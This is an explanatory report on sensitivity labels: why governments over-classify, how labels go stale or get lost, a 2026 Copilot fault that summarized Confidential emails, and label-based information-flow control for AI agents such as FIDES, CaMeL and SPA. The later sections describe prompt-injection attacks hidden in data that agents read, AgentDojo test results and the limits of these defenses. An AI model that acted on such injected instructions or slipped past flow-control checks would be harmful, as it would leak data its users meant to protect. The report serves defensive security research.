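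Academic research has mostly examined how sensitive people think information is, rather than whether they label it correctly. *Sensitive information* (2008), a doctoral dissertation based on qualitative workplace research, started from the observation that these judgments were poorly understood. In *The Workplace Information Sensitivity Appraisal (WISA) scale*, Blythe, Brown and Coventry (2022) still found a lack of empirical measurement and developed a scale that uses people's perceptions of sensitivity to predict their security behavior. An employee who scores high on such a scale and handles files carefully can still choose the wrong label.

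Researchers have agreed sensitivity judgments for some documents. The test collection mentioned above uses human reviewers' judgments of a subset of the Enron emails. Those reviewers looked for personal content, so an email about a secret merger would count as non-sensitive if it contained nothing personal. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis measured how many documents human reviewers judged correctly, with and without help from software. They studied the review of government documents before public release, but their design would also suit companies.

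Evidence about company labels is much weaker than the government audits, which checked real documents. The best workplace study cited here rests on eight interviews. Government overclassification rates can't be used to estimate company rates, because companies use default labels and automatic rules far more freely and their employees don't work under secrecy law. The rate in a given company could be lower than the government's or much higher.

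### When the label is right and the software ignores it

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's emails and files, summarized emails it should have skipped because they were labeled Confidential. Microsoft confirmed the fault. Companies rely heavily on labels to prevent this. *Control 2.2*, a practitioner's guide to configuring Copilot, describes them as the main way to control which documents it can access.

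An administrator can write a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything labeled Confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that such a rule failed and Copilot picked up correctly labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. The article cites a Microsoft advisory of February 3 that attributed the failure to a code error.

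Microsoft dated the start of the problem to January 21 in its alerts. Office365ITPros treats that as the day customers first reported it, but The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* found it unclear whether the date referred to the first reports or to a faulty update. Microsoft found the error and began sending out a fix within three hours of logging the problem on February 3. The fix was still reaching the last affected customers on February 19.

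The known harm is limited. Microsoft told The Stack that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. It did not answer the outlet's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked within or outside customers' organizations. The companies' rule had still failed, because it was meant to keep Confidential text out of all Copilot's answers, including answers to the person who wrote the text.

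Testing the whole system could have revealed this fault, but auditing the labels would not have, because every affected email could have been labeled correctly. Tony Redmond, who leads Office365ITPros, sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labeled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. By then the fix had reached his account, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Redmond thought this check of the Sent Items folder should have been an easy test for Microsoft to run before release.

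The repaired rule still protects only files that have the label. If a file has no label, Copilot uses permissions to decide what to show, and security experts told John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that employees are often allowed to open a great deal. If a manager saves an unlabeled list of planned layoffs in a folder open to the whole company, Copilot can summarize it for any employee who asks, even when the software is working correctly.

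## Why are labels set too high, and why do they go out of date?

A US official who lets a real secret out can face prosecution or lose their job, but one who marks a harmless memo Secret rarely faces any consequence. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, that this imbalance all but guarantees overclassification. The center is a law and policy institute that also campaigns for reform. Even a correct label can become wrong later, when circumstances change and nobody updates it.

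### Why officials mark too much

People have complained about the unequal penalties almost since the system began. In 1956 the Coolidge Committee, a Defense Department panel, reported that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely for overprotecting it, so subordinates erred toward protecting it. A House subcommittee reached a similar conclusion in 1958, as did the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001.

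The formal penalties for needless secrecy have become tougher. Under Obama's order, agencies may suspend or dismiss someone who overclassifies through mere negligence, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for this reason. Many agencies weren't looking for offenders either. Of 18 agencies that inspectors visited in fiscal year 2005, seven had no self-inspection program and seven more had programs that never examined a classified document. Agencies told ISOO that the equivalent of 649 full-time employees worked on self-inspection in fiscal year 2024, but that number doesn't show whether anyone is now held to account.

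Officials are also short of time. They can mark a document as classified in a few seconds, but they have to read it carefully to decide that it contains nothing secret. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted to outside reviewers that they had classified virtually everything they wrote to prepare for a decision.

The rules make marking easy. At the time of the study, an original classifier did not have to write down what damage disclosure would cause. The code "1.4(b)", which stands for foreign government information, was enough. A derivative classifier could cite an entire classification guide, which might be hundreds of pages long, without saying which entry applied.

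Many classified computer systems have a menu with a default classification level. Goitein and Shapiro think such menus encourage people to classify without thinking. ISOO, however, recommends email tools with prefilled markings, partly to avoid overclassification. Both views are plausible, since a tool can correctly format a label on an email that should not have had one.

Agency culture also encourages officials to set labels too high, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A general told an expert on secrecy that he read only documents marked Top Secret, which gives anyone who wants his attention a reason to use that mark. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher level to keep it from the staff of the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of a different agency.

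Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. In a few older cases, officials put their motives in writing. A 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to mark documents on human experiments secret if they might turn public opinion or lead to lawsuits. An FBI official explained that he had marked material from the wiretapping of Martin Luther King Top Secret to make a leak to King less likely. These records are proof of the motive in those cases, but we can't tell from them how common it is. Goitein and Shapiro concede that officials may have classified some politically awkward records, such as risk assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, by rote.

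The rules, the weak enforcement and the individual cases are well documented, but the claim that these incentives cause most overclassification is an inference. Goitein and Shapiro did not compare agencies with strict and lax penalties, or measure how much each incentive contributes. The insiders they quote disagree about the main cause. A Reagan administration national security official attributed as much as 90% of classification to agencies protecting their turf. Erwin Griswold, who as Solicitor General had asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing parts of the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment.

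### A threshold for marking a document secret

A simple model shows how unequal penalties affect labels. Suppose a document is either sensitive or harmless, and the labeler thinks it is sensitive with probability *p*. If she leaves a sensitive document open, the penalty for the leak is *L*. If she marks a harmless one secret, the penalty is *B*, for example because colleagues who need the document can't read it. Correct labels carry no penalty.

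Marking the document secret has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, and leaving it open has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. She should mark it when the second cost is larger, which happens when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. A labeler who weighs *B* and *L* correctly will therefore mark a document with a 15% chance of being sensitive. That document is probably harmless, so even reasonable caution leads to some over-labeling.

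If she feels the full harm of a leak but only a tenth of the harm of needless secrecy, because other people bear the rest, her threshold falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms, so if she felt only a tenth of each, it would return to 10%.

This shift can greatly increase the number of documents marked secret. Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 100 have a 50% chance of being sensitive, 600 have a 5% chance and 300 have no chance. With a threshold of 10%, the labeler marks only the first 100. About 50 of those are harmless, and about 30 sensitive documents among the 600 stay open. The total loss is 50 × 1 + 30 × 9, or 320. With a threshold of 1.1%, she marks 700 documents and leaves no sensitive ones open, but about 620 of the 700 are harmless. The total loss rises to 620, of which the labeler bears only 62.

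More labelers would not solve this problem. Suppose ten people assess one of the documents with a 5% chance, and their estimates range from 2% to 9%. All ten estimates are above the 1.1% threshold, so everyone marks the document secret, and taking a majority vote or averaging the estimates gives the same result. With a threshold of 10%, all ten would have left it open. The error is systematic, meaning that everyone with the same incentives makes it in the same direction. More labelers do help with careless slips. If five people each choose the wrong one of two labels 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. A company that checks its labels by asking a second employee would catch many slips, but when both employees are too cautious, it would wrongly take their agreement as evidence that the label is accurate.

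These numbers are invented, and a low threshold does not prove that incentives are bad. If a leak could get an informant killed, *L* might be 99 times *B*, and even a labeler who felt the full harm of either mistake should mark a document with a 2% chance of being sensitive. Showing that an agency's threshold is too low would require estimating the harm done by its leaks and by its needless secrecy.

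The written rules for doubtful cases have also changed. According to GAO's *Classified Information* (1993), a 1978 executive order told officials not to classify information when they had reasonable doubt, while a 1982 order told them to protect it until someone decided whether to classify it. Obama's order returned to the 1978 approach, telling officials not to classify when they had significant doubt. Read literally, that rule calls for a threshold well above 10%. An official who follows it takes a personal risk on every doubtful document, and the penalties encourage officials to classify instead.

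Company employees can have the opposite incentive. A salesperson who marks a price list Confidential may find that she can no longer email it to her own customer, so she bears the full burden of needless secrecy. If *B* is 1 and she feels only a third of a leak's harm of 9, her threshold rises to 25% and she will label too low. Employees with less need to share files may choose higher labels to be safe, as officials do, which some of Andersson's interviewees described.

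### How copying spreads an early mistake

Nearly all classification marking is derivative, so one wrong original decision can spread to many later documents.

Suppose in 2020 an official needlessly marks the opening date of a radar station Secret until 2045. An analyst mentions the date in a budget summary and, as Obama's order requires, copies the mark. A colleague uses the summary and four other Secret reports to prepare briefing slides. The four reports are Secret only until 2030, but the order requires her to use the longest period among her sources, so the slides stay Secret until 2045.

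Correcting the original mark in 2027 would not change the marks on the summary or the slides. Someone would have to find both documents, which is difficult if the writers left out their sources.

Copying also spreads labels that are too broad. The State Department had allowed its officials to classify certain documents as a whole instead of marking each paragraph. The exception was meant for documents that few outsiders would read or reuse, but GAO found paragraph markings on almost none of the department documents it examined, whatever their purpose. Someone who copies a harmless paragraph from an unmarked document can't tell from the label that it is harmless, and is likely to classify the new document too.

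A vague classification guide can cause more errors than a single bad document, because many people consult it. Goitein and Shapiro quote State Department criteria that called for classifying information about international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions" or otherwise harm US interests. To apply that standard, a derivative classifier has to make a judgment that an original classifier is supposed to have made already. A former head of ISOO said that many derivative classifiers seemed unaware that they had authority to classify only information that an original classifier had declared secret.

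Copying increases the number of wrong labels but not necessarily the percentage, because people copy correct labels too. The percentage rises when documents combine several sources, because one source with an inflated level or date is enough to inflate the label of the whole document.

### How a correct label goes out of date

Some information needs to be secret only until a particular event. A convoy's route is sensitive until the convoy arrives, and a company's quarterly results are confidential until it publishes them. If an original classifier classifies the convoy's route for the standard ten years, the label will be out of date for nearly all of that time. It would be more accurate to end the classification when the convoy arrives, but software can act on the arrival only if someone records it, which isn't necessary with a calendar date.

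For years, officials avoided setting declassification dates. The 1978 order called for declassification after six years, with exceptions, but classifiers used the six-year term only about 10% of the time. The 1982 order dropped the term and let them write "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which kept a document secret until someone at that agency reviewed it. GAO reported that from fiscal year 1988 on, only 7% of documents had a date or event for declassification, although ISOO thought that between 10% and 18% could have had one. Anyone who quoted a document with the open-ended mark had to copy that mark too.

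Original classifiers later chose shorter terms more often. In fiscal year 2010, they set a term of ten years or less 74% of the time, the highest share up to then. Obama's order banned indefinite classification and applies the 25-year limit described below to old documents with open-ended marks.

Editing can make a label wrong within minutes. Suppose a finance team deletes the salary table from a Confidential hiring plan and leaves only the interview schedule. The file's label is now too high, and it stays that way unless someone lowers it. If a colleague then pastes the table into a file marked General, that file's label becomes too low. Obama's order tries to limit overly high labels in government by directing classifiers to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the main document can stay unclassified.

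A change in the rules can make thousands of labels out of date at once. In 1985 an official who was unsure whether to classify information had to protect it, while today she must not classify it if the doubt is significant. Documents classified under either rule can carry the same label, Secret, and the 1985 label stays in force until someone removes it or it expires. Companies have a similar problem when they rename labels. If a company replaces Restricted with Highly Confidential, its old files may keep the earlier name, and a program that recognizes only the new one may treat them as unlabeled.

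Labels can also disappear when someone exports or copies information. An employee who pastes three paragraphs into a web form copies the words but not the label in the file's metadata. A table exported as plain text has no metadata to hold a label. In government, copied classified information is still legally classified, and whoever copies it must mark the new document. If they don't, a program that looks for a mark will find none. None of the audits or company studies described earlier measured how often labels are lost this way.

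### When harmless items reveal a secret together

In the aggregation problem, pieces of information that are harmless separately become sensitive together. Suppose a company is secretly planning to buy a supplier. The finance director's calendar shows two trips to the supplier's town, an invoice shows that a law firm specializing in mergers has started work, and a booking reserves a meeting room for the supplier's owner. Many employees could see any one of these records without learning much, but someone who puts all three together can guess the plan.

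Obama's order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the items reveal more together than they do separately. The collection is not classified automatically, so someone has to notice the connection.

Combinations of documents are hard to label in advance. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Nobody can review them all, and each document's label describes only that document. Giving a collection the highest label among its items doesn't help either, because a collection of General files would still be labeled General.

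The company could mark every calendar entry, invoice and room booking Confidential, but that would over-label thousands of ordinary records to protect one plan. It would also have to guess which records will matter. A room booking that reveals nothing in March may help reveal the plan in June, when someone can combine it with a newspaper report that the supplier's owner wants to sell, even though the booking and its label have not changed.

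### The 25-year limit and the review backlog

Under Obama's order, the US government automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value on December 31 of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Records without such value can stay classified beyond 25 years, until their scheduled destruction.

Agency heads may exempt information in nine categories. These include the identities of human sources, information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and war plans still in effect. Most exempted records must be declassified after 50 years. Information that would reveal a human source or a key design concept for a weapon of mass destruction can stay secret longer, and agencies may propose further exemptions in extraordinary cases. Agencies need approval from the interagency appeals panel to keep anything secret beyond 75 years.

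Other provisions delay release without requiring anyone to argue that a record is still sensitive. The 25-year period for a block of files starts from the date of its most recent record, so a 1990 letter in a block that ends in 2004 can stay secret until the end of 2029. Agencies can also take up to five extra years for media that are difficult or costly to review. According to David (2013) in *American Archivist*, President Clinton's 1995 order contained three grounds for additional delay, a later order created four more, and President Obama's order kept the first three and modified the rest.

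Goitein and Shapiro call "automatic" declassification a misnomer. Clinton's order gave agencies five years to declassify most of their older records, on the assumption that they would not read every page, but many agencies did not want to release records unread. In 1998, Congress also required page-by-page review for nuclear weapons information unless records were highly unlikely to contain any. If a record contained another agency's secrets, the other agency also had to review it. The deadline passed, and later orders extended it repeatedly.

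By 2011 the National Archives had more than 400 million pages of classified records over 25 years old. Obama had created a National Declassification Center to coordinate their review and set a deadline of December 2013. The Center finished less than 5% of the backlog in its first 18 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. In June 2013 a State Department advisory committee of historians noted "with great concern" that 358 million pages remained, according to the American Historical Association (2013). Two months later, Government Executive's *Archives on Schedule in Declassification Push* (2013) reported that the Center was on schedule and had assessed 80% of some 357 million pages. Assessing a page means deciding whether it is suitable for release, so that figure doesn't show how many pages the public could read.

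In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 390 full-time employees working on automatic declassification. If each worked 1,800 hours a year and read one page a minute, they would need more than eight years to read 357 million pages, assuming that each page needs only one reader and no new pages arrive.

Referrals between agencies add to the delay. Obama's order gives an agency one year to decide on a record that the Center refers to it. If the agency misses the deadline, its claim to secrecy lapses. But the year starts only when the Center makes the referral, and the record may already have waited a long time by then. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which advocates less secrecy, says in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that referrals still hold up historical releases for decades.

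Declassification can be slow even for records that prominent people want released. The Public Interest Declassification Board has pressed for two sets of records from the September 11 commission: a 7,000-word summary of intelligence that the president received about al-Qaeda, and 17 interviews with senior officials and experts. The commission wanted its records released as fully as possible. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), posted on the Board's blog in September 2026 as the 25th anniversary of the attacks approached, describes the Board's continuing efforts to have both sets reviewed.

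When officials review old records, they usually release them. GAO reported in 1993 that agencies had fully or partly declassified more than 90% of the material that people had asked them to review early. Between fiscal years 1996 and 2010, only 8% of the pages in such requests remained entirely secret after the first review. "Partly" can mean that the agency released most of a page or only a few lines. People also tend to request records they expect to get. This selection matters less in the Archives' routine reviews of records about 30 years old. In 1992, the Archives reviewed almost 11 million pages this way and declassified 88% of them.

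These percentages combine labels that were wrong from the start with labels that became wrong later. ISOO's inspectors judged that only 3% to 7% of the documents they checked in 1991 and 1992 were needlessly classified in whole or in part. The gap between those figures and 88% suggests that age accounts for most of the releases, although the inspectors may also have been too willing to accept the original reasons for secrecy. People with access to classified information, who tend to challenge newer documents, succeed less often. They brought 722 formal challenges in fiscal year 2010, and only 16% led to a full or partial change. Some argued that information deserved more protection, so the 16% does not measure only needless secrecy.

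## How does label-based flow control for agents work, and what does it assume?

Information-flow control is much older than AI agents. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula modeled secrecy on shared military computers. Under their model, a program that has read a Secret file may not write to a less restricted one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the confidentiality rules of its agent system to this model. In 1976, Dorothy Denning generalized the idea mathematically by treating the labels as a lattice, and agent designers still use her lattice model.

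### Labels, joins and sinks

A lattice is a set of labels, ordered from less to more restrictive, in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, and ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ is the join of the two. With the labels Public, Internal and Confidential, the join of any two is the more restrictive one, so text drawn from a Public file and an Internal file is labeled Internal.

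Some labels can't be ranked against each other. "HR only" is neither more nor less restrictive than "Legal only", because each admits people the other excludes. Their join combines both restrictions, so text that draws on an HR file and a legal file may go only to people who work in both departments.

When labels are access lists, their join contains only the people who appear on every list, so only Alex could receive a reply that drew on both Priya's and Marco's emails. Adding a source can shorten the list but never lengthen it. If two lists have nobody in common, nobody is allowed to receive the combined text unless someone makes an exception.

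A sink is a place where data leaves the controlled system, such as an outgoing email or a web request. The software checks the data's label at the sink and allows the data to leave only if every recipient may read it. In set notation, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

Agent systems also use integrity labels, which track whether data can be trusted. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything a model writes after reading it. A policy can bar untrusted data from influencing a bank transfer. This is these systems' main defense against prompt injection. Errors in Secret and Confidential marks affect only confidentiality labels, which control where data may go.

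### How FIDES tracks and hides labeled data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules in FIDES, a Microsoft system that surrounds an agent's language model with conventional software. An agent normally works in a loop. The planning model, the language model that chooses the next step, reads the conversation so far and requests a tool call. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the longer conversation and chooses again. FIDES labels every message in this loop.

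The pump manufacturer's agent has a Public price list and a harmless delivery memo marked Confidential. The manager's request and the developer's instructions count as public by default. When a tool reads the memo, its result takes the join of the labels on the tool call, the call's arguments and everything the tool read. A tool can give its whole result one label or label each field separately. With separate labels, a customer record could have a Public company name and a Confidential credit limit.

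In the simplest version of the system, the software adds the memo to the conversation. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of all its messages, so it becomes Confidential, and the policy engine stops the email to the customer, as in the earlier example. The software also reports the violation to the model, which can try another way to finish the task.

FIDES can also keep the memo out of the conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation stays Public. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. The software then replaces the name with the contents, which keep their own label.

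Suppose the manager wants the agent to send the memo to a colleague who may see Confidential files, and the price list to the customer. In the simple version, once the agent reads the memo, it can no longer email the customer. If the memo is kept in a variable instead, the agent can send both emails. It still can't send the memo to the customer, because the policy engine checks the label on the variable's contents.

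When the planning model needs information from a variable, it can open the variable, which raises the label of the conversation. It can also query an isolated second model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the joined labels of the sources.

The planning model can require a fixed form for this answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form as part of the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information while free text can carry any amount. A policy may then allow the short answer to be sent to recipients who may not receive the full document. This amounts to declassification, and it needs a limit on the number of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one value from about a million.

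### What the FIDES tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the planning model and no policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent. With policy checks, no attempts succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

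The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Checks cut the basic agent's average success rate across the four environments from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES averaged 50%. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel, where the policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

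Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably handle variables better, but it still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids. For example, many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to block when the file is untrusted.

These results mostly concern integrity. The researchers used variables only to hide untrusted data, so they did not test how well hiding confidential data preserves an agent's usefulness. The drop in completed tasks therefore can't be used to estimate how many fewer tasks an agent would complete with confidentiality checks alone.

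The benchmark had no labels, so the researchers added them. They inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients. For integrity, they marked a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The integrity labels therefore depended on knowing where the attacks were, which a company protecting real files would not know. The test shows that FIDES enforces accurate labels, but it could not show what happens when they are wrong.

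### Plans written in advance

CaMeL, presented by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, separates the planning model from the data more strictly than FIDES does. According to Girrens and Wang, one model translates the user's request into a program before any tool runs and never sees the values the program handles. A second model, which cannot change the program, interprets untrusted text. In FIDES, the planning model chooses each step as it goes and can see tool results that would not raise the conversation's label.

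CaMeL also attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it, which is more information than a position in a lattice. Each tool has its own policy for reading these records. If the pump manufacturer's program loads the price list and the memo as separate values, an email built only from the price list does not take on the memo's restrictions. These policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot, such as requiring a payment address to come from the company's own database. Girrens and Wang point out that this flexibility makes security depend on someone having written every tool's policy correctly.

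SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, also writes the whole plan first, in a small language that software can check before anything runs. It tracks how data influences decisions as well as where text is copied. For example, if the plan is to post an announcement if the secret file mentions a merger, the announcement inherits the file's label even if its wording is fixed.

When the software checks a plan in advance, it can't read the label on a file that no tool has opened yet, so it relies on a minimum label that the deployer assigned to each tool's output. A tool that reads the shared drive would give the price list and the salary table the same label, unless the deployer split the tool into several.

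In tests on AgentDojo, SPA's flow control reduced successful attacks to zero, but it also cut the task completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0% when there were no attacks. As with FIDES, integrity checks caused most of the loss, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on information from outside sources.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

A model that has read ten documents may use only one of them in its reply, so giving the reply the join of all ten labels is safe but often too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other organizations, explains that if every output takes the labels of all its inputs, everything eventually has every label. The labels then no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

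Permissive label propagation is meant to keep only the labels of the sources that influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that looks for the messages that influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label. RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues (2025), builds on this idea. It identifies the sources that mattered either by using the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, or by asking another model to judge.

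For the pump manufacturer, such a method could release a reply that quotes only the price list, even though the agent had also opened the memo. Regenerating the reply without the memo is an important safeguard, because the model can't repeat text that isn't in its input. If software only estimated the memo's influence and kept the original reply, a wrong estimate could give the reply too low a label, even with both files labeled correctly.

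The method doesn't help when the customer also asks for the delivery week. The memo then influences the reply, so the reply must be Confidential too. Permissive propagation corrects labels that spread too far from their source, but it can't detect that the memo should have been Public.

The position paper treats label propagation through language models as an open problem and suggests other approaches. Researchers could remove or alter one input and measure how the agent's actions change, or replace all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. They could also trace the flow of information directly by studying the model's internal workings.

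### Flow control in Microsoft's agent tools

Microsoft has built FIDES into Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who write agents. In June 2026 the feature was experimental and available only in Python. FIDES has three confidentiality labels: public, private and user identity, the last of which covers passwords and personal data. A developer labels what each tool returns and sets the most sensitive label that each sink accepts. In Microsoft's example, an agent that handles bug reports reads a file of passwords. This raises the conversation's label to private, so the software stops the agent from posting a public comment.

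If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this default secure, which is true for integrity, but it is permissive for confidentiality. If a tool returns payroll records without a label, the software treats them as public, and the confidentiality check lets the agent post them anywhere. An integrity rule might still stop the post, and developers can choose a stricter default.

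Labels in these tools also tend to be coarse. In the bug-report example, the file-reading tool marks every file private. Microsoft worked with GitHub, which hosts software projects, to add labels to the tool that connects agents to GitHub. Microsoft says the tool labels files from public projects public and files from private projects private. A product description in a private project is therefore labeled private, and a password that someone saved in a public project by mistake is labeled public.

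A policy can also allow flows that the labels alone would forbid. Under Microsoft's sample policy for messages in Teams, its workplace chat service, the system checks who is in a channel and asks the user before sending the members anything they aren't allowed to read. But it skips this step if everything the agent has read is trusted, on the assumption that the user then meant to share the information. An agent that has misunderstood its user could therefore send a confidential file to the wrong channel without breaking the policy.

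Few commercial agents have anything similar. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. As of April 2026, none let users label data or mark how far to trust it, while 15 asked users to approve individual actions. The researchers think labels aren't widely used partly because they require an unfamiliar way of thinking about where data comes from.

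### How Copilot labels the files it creates

Label inheritance is more widely available in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Copilot generates content from labeled documents, it applies the most restrictive of their labels to the result, according to Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs*. Copilot in Word has done this for new drafts since early 2024. According to Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, Microsoft extended the rule in its release notes of July 1, 2026 to files that Copilot generates itself, which had not inherited labels automatically before. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) describes the same change. If Copilot can't apply a label, it notifies the user.

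Kusenberg, a consultant on Microsoft's compliance tools, tested the new rule with an invented company acquisition. Copilot turned a conversation marked Highly Confidential into a Word report, which received the same label without Kusenberg choosing it. The report contained no secrets, since all the data was fictional. Kusenberg describes this as classifying the report by its provenance rather than by a fresh judgment of its content.

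Copilot's rule also differs from a lattice join in some cases. Microsoft ranks labels by a priority number that each company's administrators assign, and notes that a higher number usually means more restrictive permissions. Suppose "HR only" has priority 7 and "Legal only" has priority 8. Under the behavior Microsoft describes, a report that draws on both kinds of file becomes "Legal only" and takes on that label's protection settings, so a lawyer outside HR could open text from an HR file. A true join would admit only people in both departments. The two rules agree when each label admits only people whom the label below it also admits.

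Microsoft lets an inherited label replace a lower label that someone chose by hand, but never a higher one. If an employee marks a draft General and then has Copilot add a paragraph from a Confidential file, the draft becomes Confidential, even if the paragraph contains only the company's postal address.

In April 2026, Copilot did not recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so a summary of a Confidential chat did not inherit the chat's label. The label on a meeting invitation covered the text but not the date or the list of recipients.

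Copilot's inheritance rule performs the join, but it only puts a label on the new file. Other software has to read that label at the sink and decide whether the file may leave the company, and the company has to configure that check.

### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues define the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES as explicit secrecy. The definition compares any two versions of all the data the agent's tools can reach that match in everything labeled public but may differ in everything labeled secret. Explicit secrecy holds if any given sequence of agent steps has the same effect on the public data in both versions. Someone who sees only the public data then learns nothing about the secrets from what those steps write there.

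The definition doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Someone who notices that the agent opened the payroll tool after reading a secret message may guess what the message was about. The definition also excludes clues such as timing or the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that covers the choice of steps, but it would in effect forbid the agent from using any tool that might write to a public place after using one that might read a secret.

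The guarantee also does not cover wrong source labels. Suppose someone labels a salary list public. Explicit secrecy only compares versions of the data that match in everything labeled public, so it does not compare two versions with different salaries. The agent can email the entire list to a stranger and still satisfy the definition. Girrens and Wang's rule has the same limit, because it compares the data's label with the label its destination accepts, and both labels are inputs to the system.

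The designers state this assumption openly. Costa and colleagues assume that data already carries labels or that software can infer them from the data or its context. They acknowledge that their own inferred labels may be wrong, since an email may also have reached people not listed in its address lines. Girrens and Wang treat the deployer's labels and tool policies as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes labels, and the mechanisms that propagate and enforce them, among the components whose correctness everything else depends on.

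| System | Where the confidentiality label comes from |
|---|---|
| FIDES, as tested | Inferred from the task, such as an email's sender and recipients |
| CaMeL | A record of each value's origin and permitted recipients |
| SPA | The deployer's settings for each tool, and labels stored with earlier results |
| Agent Framework | The developer of each tool, or a default of public |
| GitHub's agent connection | Whether the project is public or private |
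| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The labels on the source files, which people, defaults or automatic rules applied |

Microsoft also bases its guarantee on labels that an attacker can't manipulate. This protects a label from tampering after someone has applied it, but the label can still be wrong if an author picked the wrong one or a template applied one that nobody chose.

The condition for real secrecy follows from the check at the sink. For each source document *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the people its label permits and *T*(*d*) the people who should have access. If a message draws on documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the software ensures that its recipients *R* satisfy

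*R* ⊆ *S*(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*d*ₙ).

The organization wants the same statement to hold with *T* in place of *S*. It can be sure of that only if *S*(*d*) ⊆ *T*(*d*) for every source, meaning that no label admits anyone who should be excluded. A single label that wrongly admits one person can let a secret out, even if the software works correctly.

Labels that are too strict satisfy this condition, so over-labeling never breaks the secrecy guarantee. The guarantee also does not ensure that permitted people receive anything. If a company gave every file an empty access list, its agent would meet the condition but could not send the files' contents to anyone.

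## What happens when the labels are wrong?

An agent may open ten or twenty documents to write one email, and flow-control software combines all their labels. A small error rate per document can therefore become a large one per email.

### How over-labeling adds up

Suppose a company uses only two labels, Secret and Public, and its agent may email outsiders only if everything it has read is Public. Each harmless document has a chance *q* of carrying a Secret label by mistake. To answer a customer, the agent reads *k* documents, all of them harmless. The email should go out, but it does so only if all *k* labels are right. If the errors are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the software blocks the email with probability

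1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

The table gives this probability for four error rates.

| Harmless documents marked Secret | 1 document read | 5 read | 10 read | 20 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 26% | 26% | 78% | 95% | over 99% |

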